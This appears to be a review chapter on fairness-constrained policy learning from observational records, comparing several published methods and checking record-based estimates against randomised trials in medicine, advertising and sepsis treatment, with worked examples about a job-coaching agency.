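The part $f$ depends on the person but not on the action, such as the 50% and 40% of applicants who find work without coaching. The part $h$ is an effect of the action that is the same for both groups, and $g$ is an effect that depends on the group. When group membership changes what an action does, statisticians call it moderation. The moderation-breaking constraint therefore limits how far the average of $g$ under the new policy may differ between any two groups:

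$$\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid S=s]-\mathbb{E}[g\mid S=s']\big)^2\le\epsilon.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the constraint stricter. The constraint leaves out $f$ because no action can change it. Gultchin and colleagues illustrate this with a company that wants more job applications and a better mix of applicants. The company can't change which industries people from different cultures prefer, but it can recruit at events run by minority groups and choose outreach that works equally well for everyone. Gultchin and colleagues recommend this constraint when the decision maker considers the gap illegitimate.

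The same outcomes can be split in many ways, which makes this difficult. Here are three splits of the coaching effect, each with the policy that adds the most jobs when $\epsilon$ is zero.

| Shared effect $h$ | Group-specific effect $g$, group 1 and group 2 | People coached | Extra jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 and 8 | 218 from group 1, 82 from group 2 | 32.7 | 10 points |
| 8 | 4 and 0 | 200 from group 2 | 16 | 2 points |
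| 12 | 0 and −4 | 300 from group 1 | 36 | 14.5 points |

If the shared effect is 8, the agency has to leave 100 places empty, because coaching anyone in group 1 would break the constraint. If it is 12, the constraint allows the policy with the widest gap. All three splits predict the same placement rates, so more data would not help the agency choose among them.

Gultchin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They estimate the three parts with a neural network and note that $g$ could absorb the other two. If it absorbed $f$, the constraint would apply to the whole gap in placement rates rather than the effects of coaching. They saw no sign of this in their experiments and suggest changes to the network that might prevent it. An agency would do better to set the split in advance. For yes-or-no actions, their appendix counts the whole effect of the action as $g$, as in the top row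 of the table. The problem then becomes a linear programme, a standard calculation that maximises a total under fixed limits.

### Sharing the benefit of a new policy

The second constraint, which Gultchin and colleagues call equal benefit, compares the new policy with the baseline policy. It requires the change in people's outcomes to have the same distribution in every group. It suits a decision maker who wants to keep a preference already in place, such as tax relief for working mothers. It also suits one who can't close a gap but doesn't want to widen it. Gultchin and colleagues give the example of an update to a health app that younger users are likely to enjoy more than older ones.

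This is stricter than giving both groups the same average gain. Two groups might each gain 3 points on average, but in one everybody gains a little, while in the other some people gain a lot and others lose.

Nobody can observe this distribution directly, because each person has an outcome under only one of the two policies. Suppose 100 people from group 2 receive coaching and 48 find work, when 40 would have found work without it. Coaching may have helped eight people and harmed nobody. The totals would be the same if, though this is unlikely, coaching helped 48 people who would not have found work and harmed all 40 who would have.

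The distribution therefore has to be bounded. Gultchin and colleagues assume that a person's outcomes under the old and new policies follow a joint normal distribution with the same variance $V$. If the average gain for people of some kind is $m$, the share whose gain is at most $z$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m}{\sqrt{2V(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the unknown correlation between the two outcomes. Trying every value of $\rho$ from −1 to 1 gives the bounds. For a test on which scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the new policy adds 8 points on average, the share of people who do worse is close to zero if $\rho$ is near 1, and 34% if $\rho$ is −1.

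The algorithm then looks for a policy under which the groups have the same lower and upper bounds. Equal bounds give no evidence that one group benefits differently, but they don't prove that the groups benefit equally, because each group's true distribution could lie anywhere between its bounds. The assumption of normality also fits test scores or earnings much better than whether someone finds a job. Gultchin and colleagues mention bounds that don't require this assumption, but these can be very wide.

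### The tests on schools and infants

Their experiments used real records with partly invented decisions and outcomes. The first set covered 345 New York City schools, and the sensitive attribute was whether most students were white. The researchers invented a funding level for each school and a formula for how funding affected the share of students taking college entrance exams. They resampled these schools to make 20,000 records for testing the moderation-breaking constraint.

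The second set came from a programme that gave child care and home visits to premature babies with low birth weights. The action was the number of days a child took part, the outcome was a cognitive test score at age three, and the sensitive attribute was whether the mother was white. In reality families chose how many days to attend, but the experiment assumed an official could set the number. Models fitted to the original data generated the actions and scores for another 20,000 records.

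A policy that chooses amounts of funding or days can easily recommend more than anyone in the records received. Gultchin and colleagues limit this with action clipping. For each kind of person, they find the lowest and highest action in the records, then let the policy go beyond that range on either side by a chosen multiple of its width, which they set at one. If similar children had attended for between 100 and 200 days, the policy could choose anything from 0 to 300. The allowed range is three times as wide as the range in the records, so the model's predictions for much of it are extrapolations.

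In both experiments, the moderation-breaking policy did better than the baseline policy. Loosening the constraint raised the average outcome further, but most of the increase went to majority-white schools or the children of white mothers. Under a strict constraint, the policy gave majority-white schools less funding and the children of white mothers fewer days, and gave the other groups as much as clipping allowed.

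Gultchin and colleagues tested equal benefit only on the schools, because the infant data did not suit its assumptions. Tightening the constraint hardly changed the average outcome, but this is weak evidence that equal benefit can be achieved with little loss. Only about 24 schools, or 7% of the data, were majority-white, and their estimated outcome was implausibly high. The researchers think their weighting method may have extrapolated badly to such a small group. The same weighting also favours policies that resemble past practice, which limited how much the constrained and unconstrained policies could differ.

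These experiments show that the constraints change the policy in the intended direction. But the researchers wrote the formula for the effect of funding themselves, so a school district can't use the results to predict how many more students would sit the exams. The method assumes no unmeasured confounders, and that the policy doesn't gradually change the people or institutions it affects.

### Planning for a fairer world

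Nabi and colleagues attribute unfairness to particular causal paths. Their example is a child abuse hotline, where screeners decide which families a caseworker should visit. A family's race should not directly affect that decision. But race may be associated with circumstances that predict abuse, and it may be acceptable for screeners to consider those circumstances.

Suppose, with invented figures, that screeners send a caseworker to 25% of white families and 40% of Black families. If they treated those white families as they treat Black families, they would send one to 33%. The direct effect of race is 33 − 25 = 8 points, which is forbidden. The other 7 points come from differences in the families' circumstances. Nabi and colleagues would leave policymakers, legal experts and the public to decide whether race may affect screening through those circumstances. In their illustration, race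 also must not affect whether the authorities take a child away, either directly or through the screener's decision.

They next construct a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real data, measured by KL divergence, in which every forbidden effect is zero or nearly so. They adjust only the models of the sensitive attribute and of the circumstances it influences, and leave decisions and outcomes unconstrained. They prove that the fairness conditions hold in the adjusted distribution whichever policy the organisation picks.

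New families still come from the real world, where their circumstances may reflect the unfairness that the method is meant to remove. The policy therefore can't use a family's actual race or circumstances. It either averages over the values these might have in the fair world or replaces them with values drawn at random from that world. Both options lose information. For example, if a parent's criminal record is one of the circumstances, the policy can't consider whether a particular parent has one, even when it matters to a child's safety.

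Nabi and colleagues had no hotline data, so they tested the method on other data. In a simulation with 5,000 people and two decisions in a row, the policy in force had an average outcome of 4.82. One way of learning a policy raised this to 7.22 without fairness conditions and to 6.10 with them. Another raised it to 7.62 without them and to 6.27 with them. In both cases, the fairness conditions reduced the improvement by nearly half.

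They also used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants who had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The researchers treated a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a decision to jail someone before trial, which made the baseline jail rate 28.9%. They had to invent a measure of success, in which releasing someone who doesn't reoffend counts as 1, jailing anyone counts as −1, and releasing someone who reoffends counts as $-\theta$. By this measure, release is better when the chance of reoffending is below $2/(1+\theta)$, which is 67% if $\theta$ is 2 and 50% if it is 3.

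At values of $\theta$ between 2 and 3 where the fair and unrestricted policies differed, both jailed fewer people than the baseline. Above 3, both jailed more, so a policy that is fair by this definition may still jail more people than before, depending on the value chosen for $\theta$. For most values, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap than the unrestricted one, but it did not close the gap because the researchers had allowed race to affect decisions through prior convictions. If police arrest and charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, that influence is also unfair.

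Gultchin and colleagues object to planning in a world that the decision maker can't bring about. Suppose coaching adds only 8 points for group 2 because some employers turn its members away, and would add 12 if they didn't. Coaching 30% of each group would add 36 jobs in a world without such employers, but it adds 33.6 in the real one. Their method plans with the 8 points, because an agency that can only hand out coaching places can't control employers. The method's forecasts are more realistic as a result, but it takes the employers' behaviour as given.

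Both approaches need someone to specify what causes what, though Nabi and colleagues' approach needs a much more detailed account. Frauen and colleagues doubt that organisations often know the causal structure well enough. Counterfactual fairness, another causal approach that Bian and colleagues describe, has a similar problem. In their example, a woman called Nancy scores 59 on an admissions test but would have scored 50 as a man. Her chance of admission must equal that of the man she would have been, with his score of 50, but nobody can observe that score.

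### Returning no policy when fairness is uncertain

A policy that looks fair in the records may turn out unfair when the agency uses it, because the estimated gap contains sampling error. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, address this with an algorithm called RobinHood. The user chooses or writes a definition of fairness and sets an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The researchers prove that the chance of the algorithm returning an unfair policy is no higher than this limit. If the data can't support this guarantee, the algorithm returns no solution.

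RobinHood calculates an upper bound on unfairness and accepts a policy only if the bound is within the limit. Suppose the agency will tolerate a gap of 5 points and considers a policy of coaching group 2 first, which has an estimated gap of 3.5 points. Even if the agency could observe 1,000 people under this policy, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.95 points. The 95% upper bound would be 3.5 + 1.645 × 3.95 = 10 points, so RobinHood would reject the policy. The agency would need about 19,000 people for the same estimate to pass, and more if it had to reweight old records.

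Metevier and colleagues tried the algorithm on three applications, including a tutoring system for which they ran a user study. The assurance is useful where an unfair policy would do serious harm. But the algorithm will probably find that a small organisation has too little data, and the organisation then keeps its current policy, which may be less fair than the one the algorithm rejected.

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, give up this assurance in return for better average results. They limit the gap in average outcomes between groups and let the algorithm find the right penalty for each point of the gap, like the 0.73 of a job per point in the coaching example. The penalty rises when the gap exceeds the limit, which gives more weight to outcomes in the worse-off group, and falls when the gap is within the limit. If the penalty goes too high,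 the weight on the better-off group becomes negative, and the algorithm starts to favour policies that make that group's results worse. An organisation should cap the penalty to prevent this.

The researchers applied the method to 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect a prescription. The policy chose among 12 sending times.

| Policy | Women who collected | Men who collected | Gap |
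|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Best average, no limit on the gap | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Limited gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

With the limit, women did 1 point worse and men 2 points better than without it, and both groups did better than under past practice. But the figures for the two new policies are estimates from the records. In the past, a message went out as soon as the medicine was ready, and Guo and colleagues treat the timing as if it were random. If pharmacies prepare some kinds of medicine at particular times of day, the estimates may partly reflect the kind of medicine instead of the timing of the message.

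Guo and colleagues also compared their method with RobinHood on three public datasets turned into decision problems. In one, the policy had to choose among four categories of how recently a person had used drugs, where random guesses are right about 25% of the time. With a limit of 3 points on the gap between education levels, RobinHood was right 14% of the time in one test, and the newer method was right 52% of the time. However, the newer method's average gap on the test data exceeded the limit in six of 15 comparisons, and RobinHood's did in five. Some of these results may be noise, since small samples tend to exaggerate small gaps, but an organisation should treat the limit as a target that the policy may miss.

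With more than two groups, the algorithm targets the pair with the largest gap at each step. In one test on the drug data, with people grouped into three levels of education, this reduced the largest gap from 10 points to 5.5, but the share of correct choices fell from 51.5% to 48.8%.

### Equal treatment and the worse-off group

Other characteristics can reveal a person's sensitive attribute, so leaving the attribute out of the data does not guarantee action fairness in the stricter sense. FairPol, the method by Frauen and colleagues, is meant to remove information about the attribute using three neural networks. One network condenses each person's characteristics into a shorter description. Another predicts the outcome from this description, and a third predicts the person's group. Training adjusts the description until the outcome is easy to predict and the group is hard to predict. The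 policy then bases its decisions only on this description.

FairPol can also promote outcome fairness, either by penalising the gap between the groups' average outcomes (envy-free fairness) or by making the worse-off group's average outcome as high as possible (max-min fairness). Frauen and colleagues tested the options on 3,000 simulated loan applicants. The table gives the average outcome using one of their three estimation methods. Every policy except the first is meant to satisfy action fairness.

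| Policy | Overall | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness only | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness alone cut the worse-off group's result to almost nothing. Max-min fairness restored that group's result but halved the other group's. Frauen and colleagues write that max-min fairness improved on the unrestricted policy for the worse-off group, but by their own figures that group got 0.73 under max-min fairness and 0.74 under the unrestricted policy. The penalty on the gap between the groups also gave unstable results. With their two other estimation methods, the worse-off group averaged only 0.32 and 0.34.

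Without action fairness, max-min fairness would have changed nothing here. Frauen and colleagues prove that a policy free to use the sensitive attribute can do the best for each group separately, so it doesn't have to trade one group's outcomes against the other's. This holds only if the organisation has enough resources for both groups. With 300 coaching places, raising the worse-off group's placement rate as far as possible means coaching everyone in group 2 first, which results in eight fewer jobs overall.

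To avoid lowering a group's results for no benefit, one can discard any policy if another does better for one group and no worse for the others, then choose the fairest of the rest. Bian and colleagues attribute this approach to Viviano and Bradic. If the lender could lawfully use the sensitive attribute, this approach would rule out the policy that gives both groups 0.73.

On real data, the differences were much smaller. Frauen and colleagues used 24,646 records from Oregon, where a 2008 lottery offered low-income adults free health insurance through Medicaid. They wanted a policy that would reduce people's medical costs without depending on sex. Action fairness lowered the correlation between sex and the recommendation from 0.129 to 0.015, while the estimated benefit fell only from 0.137 to 0.130. Under max-min fairness, the estimated benefit for men, who benefited less than women, was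 0.100, compared with 0.101 under the unrestricted policy. The researchers used people's decision to sign up, rather than the lottery's offer, as the action, so they still had to adjust for confounders.

### When both kinds of fairness are impossible

Bian and colleagues work out when a policy can satisfy outcome fairness, alone or together with action fairness. In the coaching example, no policy can satisfy outcome fairness. However many places the agency has, group 1's placement rate must lie between 50% and 62%, and group 2's between 40% and 48%, so the rates can't be equal. The smallest possible gap is 2 percentage points, which results from coaching everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1.

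Satisfying both conditions is harder. If everyone has the same chance of coaching, group 1 leads by 10 points when no one is coached and by 14 when everyone is, so it leads whatever that chance is. The two groups' rates could be equal only if group 1 did better under one action and group 2 did at least as well under the other.

When no policy is perfectly fair, Bian and colleagues look for policies that can't improve one kind of fairness without worsening the other, and among these they seek good overall results. Adding the two kinds of unfairness into one weighted score can miss such policies. Suppose policy P has an action unfairness of 0 and an outcome unfairness of 10, policy R has 10 and 0, and policy Q has 6 and 6. With equal weights, P and R score 5 and Q scores 6. With any other weights, either P or R scores even less than 5, so Q never wins, although it is the only balanced choice.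 Bian and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the two weighted scores, and with equal weights this picks Q. (If the organisation could toss a coin between P and R, it might do better still, but many policy classes don't allow such mixtures.)

Their method also lets an organisation maximise one outcome and measure fairness by another. An insurer can maximise revenue while checking that customers in both groups benefit equally from their policies, since one group may pay the same premiums as the other but wait longer for claims or have them refused more often. Bian and colleagues applied the method to Belgian motor insurance and to the training programme where they had found unequal access to internships. They report that it was fairer on both measures than competing methods, with only a modest loss of revenue.

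### Policies that staff can read

The Swiss study by Bearth and colleagues uses policy trees, which sort people with a few yes-or-no questions, rather than neural networks, whose choices a caseworker can't explain to an applicant. Before building the tree, the researchers transform characteristics such as earnings so that they no longer reveal the sensitive attribute. Afterward, they translate the tree's thresholds back into ordinary units so that staff can read them.

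The translation can expose a conflict between the two versions of action fairness. A question about whether someone is in the lowest-earning 40% of their own sex will usually become a different earnings threshold in francs for men than for women. The courses are then spread evenly between the sexes, but a man and a woman with the same earnings may get different courses. At least the tree makes this difference visible, so a lawyer or an applicant can challenge it.

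Bearth and colleagues estimate that making the policy much fairer would reduce employment among the Swiss jobseekers by relatively little. That estimate relies on the same limited evidence about some programmes as their unrestricted policy does.

### Choosing a method

An organisation that is not allowed to use the sensitive attribute, or that hands out something people value in itself, should begin with action fairness. If it records only a few characteristics, it can leave out the sensitive attribute and check by hand whether the remaining ones act as proxies for it. With hundreds of characteristics, it may need something like FairPol. Either way, it should compare each group's results with those under the unrestricted policy, in case equal treatment has left one group worse off, as it did in the loan simulation.

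If the main worry is that a new policy will widen an existing gap, the method by Guo and colleagues is a practical choice, with the limit set at the gap in the records. The equal-benefit constraint is worth the extra assumptions when the decision maker also cares how many people in each group lose, and the outcome is something like earnings or a test score. If the existing gap is illegitimate, limiting further damage is too weak an aim, and the organisation should find out how far it can narrow the gap and what it would have to give up for each point.

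Nabi and colleagues' approach makes sense when people broadly agree on how the unfairness arises and which causal paths are wrong. It is a poor choice if the policy would have to ignore facts relevant to someone's safety. RobinHood suits an organisation that has a lot of data and an acceptable policy already in place, because the organisation can keep that policy if RobinHood returns no answer.

The agency doesn't need these methods for its coaching places, because it has only two groups, a yes-or-no action and a fixed number of places. It can put the estimated effects into a linear programme and try several limits on the gap. Its director can then compare the jobs and placement rates under each limit and choose one. If the effects also differ by experience or education, a short policy tree would let caseworkers apply the rule and explain it to the people who don't get a place.

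## Testing how far a policy learned from records can be trusted

The agency estimated from its files that 50% of applicants would find work if everyone took course A, compared with 45% under the caseworkers' own choices. Nobody has tried putting everyone on course A. The agency can judge how far to trust such an estimate by comparing conclusions that researchers drew from records with the results of randomised trials on the same questions.

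### Hormone therapy

Doctors once prescribed hormones after menopause partly to protect women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 review of observational studies in which women taking oestrogen with progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to this combination or a placebo. The trial's report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), found a 29% higher risk of coronary heart disease among women assigned to hormones. The organisers stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up because of breast cancer and because the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

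For every 10,000 women who took hormones for a year, there were seven more coronary events, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers, but five fewer hip fractures. The added risk for one woman is small, but among a million users it would mean about 700 extra coronary events a year.

Women who took hormones may have been healthier to begin with, but the way the older studies counted time probably mattered too. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten in 1,000 women normally have a heart attack each year. Among every 1,000 who start hormones, 20 have one in the first year and eight in each later year, because the most vulnerable have already had theirs. A trial counts heart attacks from the first pill, so it includes the first-year increase. A study that enrols women who have already taken hormones for a year includes only the later, lower rate, which makes hormones appear to prevent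 heart attacks. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes this kind of mismatch as a commonly cited reason for the disagreement. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalysed one of the older studies using the trial's design, and much of the disagreement disappeared.

The trial also did not settle what every woman should do. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began removing its most prominent warnings from hormone-based menopause drugs. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that officials pointed to studies suggesting few risks for women who start before 60 and within ten years of menopause symptoms, though some doctors thought the process behind the decision was flawed. A policy has to suit particular kinds of people, and a trial's average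 over women aged 50 to 79 may be a poor guide for a woman of 52.

### Repeating drug trials with insurance records

In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, used US insurance claims to try to reproduce 32 drug trials. For each trial, they looked for patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs, and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. They registered the plan before looking at results. They chose trials that seemed possible to copy, so their success rate is probably higher than an ordinary study's.

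Their main measure was usually the hazard ratio, which is the rate of bad outcomes on the tested treatment divided by the rate on the other treatment. A ratio below 1 favours the tested treatment.

| Trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
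| IMPACT (lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

When researchers used insurance claims to try to reproduce the LEADER trial, adjustment removed most of an exaggerated benefit. For SAVOR-TIMI, it removed only about half, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86 excluded the trial's result. That trial compared the new drug with a placebo, but the researchers compared it with a much cheaper, established drug. Patients on the expensive new drug were probably better off in ways that insurance claims don't show.

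IMPACT is a different kind of failure. Its participants had to stop their usual maintenance treatment when they entered the trial, so some lost a medicine that was helping. Ordinary patients rarely do this, so the trial and the records measured different effects.

Of the estimates from records, 66% fell within the trial's confidence interval. The share was 88% for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy closely and 50% for the other 16. The researchers made this division after the fact, so it may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The correlation between the estimates from records and the trial results was 0.82 overall, but leaving out one or two outlying trials changed it to values from 0.44 to 0.86.

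The researchers also checked 35 outcomes whose results they could roughly predict. The records matched expectations for 83% of them, but these checks were poor predictors of whether the records would agree with a trial's main result. SAVOR-TIMI passed its check, while five of the six trials with a failed check still agreed strongly with the records.

Predicting the result of an unfinished trial is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the analysis to fit a known answer. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) give predictions for seven trials, including two of the original 32, in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*. Six of the trials now have results, and four of those six predictions fell within the trial's confidence interval. One of the four trials ended early with an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, which was easy to fall within. Of the two predictions that fell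 outside the interval, one showed no difference between diabetes treatments (1.01), but the trial showed a benefit (0.79). The other, for two anticoagulants, had the right direction but understated the difference (0.67, compared with 0.44 in the trial).

The largest review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), covers a broader mix of studies and gives weaker results. It compared 106 pairs, each consisting of a trial and an attempt to copy it using records. On average the two kinds of study gave almost the same answer, and the correlation was 0.58. But only 59% of the estimates from records were within 20% of the trial's, so the average agreement came partly from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. All these attempts were made after the trial was published. The review also cites Hemkens and colleagues, who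 found that in 16 cases where the study of records came out before the trial, the studies of records markedly exaggerated the benefits. An organisation that uses records to avoid an experiment also has no trial to copy.

Sometimes an older trial can help. Wang and Schneeweiss propose reproducing a finished trial from the records, then using the same method on a new question and correcting for the error found the first time. An agency with an old trial of course B could reproduce that trial before studying, say, a shorter version of B. The correction assumes that both questions produce a similar error, which nobody can test. When Wang and Schneeweiss tried this approach on an injected diabetes drug and then its oral form, two ordinary ways of adjusting for confounders gave small errors in opposite directions.

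### Advertising

More data about each person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 large experiments at Facebook to test two methods that estimate an advertisement's effect without an experiment. Even with over 5,000 characteristics for each user, neither method could reliably recover the effects that the experiments had measured. For the earliest of three stages on the way to a purchase, the median estimate was an 83% increase with one method and 173% with the other. For the last stage, the median estimates were 24% and 64%.

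An advertising platform chooses who sees an advertisement, often picking people who seem likely to respond, and an analyst has to correct for that selection. In the drug comparisons that worked best, the analysts compared people who had just started one of two treatments for the same illness, and the records captured the outcome well.

The agency partly resembles both. Comparing people who start A with people who start B is safer than comparing either group with people who took no course. But its caseworkers, like the platform, chose partly by guessing how each person would do.

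### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempts to learn a medical policy from records concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They adjust both as the patient's condition changes, but disagree about how much to give and when.

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented a program called the AI Clinician. Becker's Hospital Review's *‘AI Clinician’ outperforms physicians in treating sepsis patients* reports that they trained it on 17,000 intensive-care cases and tested it on 79,000 others. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the program sorts patients into states using measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. It estimates from the records how well each treatment turns out in each state, then recommends the one with the highest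 estimate. It made a decision every four hours and recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the patients had received.

"Outperforms" was too strong a word. None of the 79,000 patients received a treatment because the program recommended it. The researchers estimated its results by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as it would have done, but few patients' treatment matches the program's choices for long. If a doctor and the program agree on 60% of decisions, the chance that they agree on all 18 decisions over three days is $0.6^{18}$, or about one in 10,000. About eight of the 79,000 patients would then have had the program's treatment throughout. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Komorowski co-wrote, examines the difficulties of such evaluations.

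Picking the treatment with the highest estimate can also be dangerous. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a criticism by Jeter and colleagues that the method may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. The usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while a rare treatment can look good by chance. If 60% of such patients die whatever doctors do, and the records contain ten rare treatments, each given to five patients, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the ten shows no more than one death. The program would then choose that treatment for its apparent death rate of 20% or less, though it is no better than the others.

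The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had limited the program to decisions doctors made relatively often. They also stressed that they had tested it only on past data and had not published a medical device. This limit on decisions reduces the danger, but a treatment that is common overall can still be rare among the sickest patients.

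*Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes a more basic problem with using the program in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. The program has since entered a study of how it runs in real time in intensive care, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*.

### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS). Patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors can then add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin. They tested the rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

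The rule makes one yes-or-no decision an hour for up to five days. In the outside hospitals, it would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors did what the rule would have done (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

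OVISS has clear advantages over the AI Clinician. It makes a single yes-or-no choice, so there are fewer rare treatments to skew what it learns, and its result was similar across three outside datasets. But the result depended on the researchers' settings. The link with survival was no longer statistically significant when they divided time into two-hour blocks, or when they gave equal weight to each part of the program's measure of success.

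Even a modest hidden confounder could explain the whole result, since it would only need to be associated by a factor of 1.46 with both following the rule and the risk of death. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and either could be a confounder that strong.

The researchers also tested for an effect on whether patients died in an odd or an even time block, which should not exist. They found none, but the interval of 0.94 to 1.44 was wide enough to include a false association as strong as the main result.

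Randomised trials give less reason for optimism about vasopressin in general. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled estimate that drugs of this kind reduce the risk of death by 5%, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase, and treats the larger benefit in OVISS as a reason for caution. However, those trials mostly tested whether to give vasopressin, and the best time to start could still matter. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a trial of 778 patients that found no overall survival benefit, but among less severely ill patients, 26.5% died within 28 days on vasopressin compared with 35.7% without it.

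A trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho tests when to start vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, each hospital alternates between starting it early, at the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine, and late, at 0.4. Doctors can still depart from the strategy for any patient, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. If fewer patients die under the early strategy, that would support the earlier use of vasopressin that OVISS favours, but it would not test the learned rule itself, which also uses organ damage, blood lactate and time since the shock began. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it.

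### Steps before release

An agency can catch many errors before a new policy affects anybody. It should first set aside some of its files until it has chosen a policy. If it compares 100 equally good policies, and chance typically shifts each estimate by 2 points, the best-looking one will seem about 5 points better than it is. Testing that policy on the unused files removes this bias, and if those files are the most recent, the test may also show that the policy is out of date. It can't reveal a hidden confounder, because the same caseworkers made the decisions in all the files.

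Testing the policy on files from other offices or agencies shows whether it depends on local habits or on information that others don't collect. Agreement between sites is reassuring only about factors that differ between them. If no office records motivation, just as no hospital dataset in OVISS included the source of infection, the results can be wrong in the same way at every site.

The agency then needs separate results for each group, with their uncertainty. If it set aside 300 files and 60 came from group 2, the standard error of that group's placement rate would be at least 6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a loss of 10 points. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences by race, sex or age, but one of their datasets had only 86 Black patients, so finding no difference for that group is weak evidence that the policy is fair.

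Comparing the new policy with the baseline policy shows where the predicted gain comes from. If only one applicant in ten would be assigned a different course and the overall placement rate would rise by 1 percentage point, the rate for those applicants must rise by 10 points. Caseworkers can judge whether a gain that large is plausible. The comparison tends to favour the new policy if caseworkers made good use of information they never recorded, because their past results include the benefit of that information, which the new policy would lose.

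The next step is to run the program silently for a few months. It makes a recommendation for every new applicant and the agency logs it, but caseworkers decide without seeing it. This reveals missing data, late results and strange recommendations under real conditions. Afterwards, the agency can also ask caseworkers about the cases where they and the program disagreed. If they often mention something that isn't in the files, such as an applicant's plan to move away, the agency has found a possible confounder before the program has influenced any decisions.

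Silent running can't show what would have happened to those applicants under the recommended course, since they took the other one. It also can't show how staff will respond to the program. In the pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored their new recommendation tool, and a silent test would not have revealed this beforehand.

Eventually, the agency has to try the new policy on a few applicants. It can begin in one office, let caseworkers overrule the program, and decide in advance what results would make it stop. This would expose a disaster or a practical failure, but smaller harms would be hard to detect. With 200 applicants under each policy, the standard error of the difference in placement rates is 5 points. The agency would need nearly 1,600 applicants under each policy, more than three years' intake in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point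 drop. If it simply compared the results with the previous year's, it could also mistake a change in the local job market for an effect of the policy.

Using a lottery to decide which offices or applicants go first makes the comparison much more trustworthy, but it also makes the staged release an experiment, which the agency has to justify.

### How strong the records must be

Suppose the records suggest that a new course would raise the placement rate by 5 percentage points, but that if they are wrong, it would lower the rate by 5 points. The agency has 1,000 applicants a year and will keep whichever course it chooses for five years. It can move everyone to the new course now, or give it to a random half for a year and then adopt whichever course had the higher rate.

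| | Move everyone now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Records right | 250 more jobs | 225 more jobs |
| Records wrong | 250 fewer jobs | 25 fewer jobs |

A trial that always gave the right answer would lose 25 jobs if the records are right and save 225 if they are wrong, so skipping it would be better only if the chance that the records are wrong is below 10%. A trial of this size would give the wrong answer about 6% of the time, which raises the threshold to about 15%. The longer the agency will use the policy, the surer it has to be that the records are right before skipping the trial. Over ten years, the threshold with a perfect trial is 5%.

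This counts only jobs and leaves out consent and who bears the losses. It also assumes that the agency would never discover its mistake, because nobody would be left on the old course for comparison.

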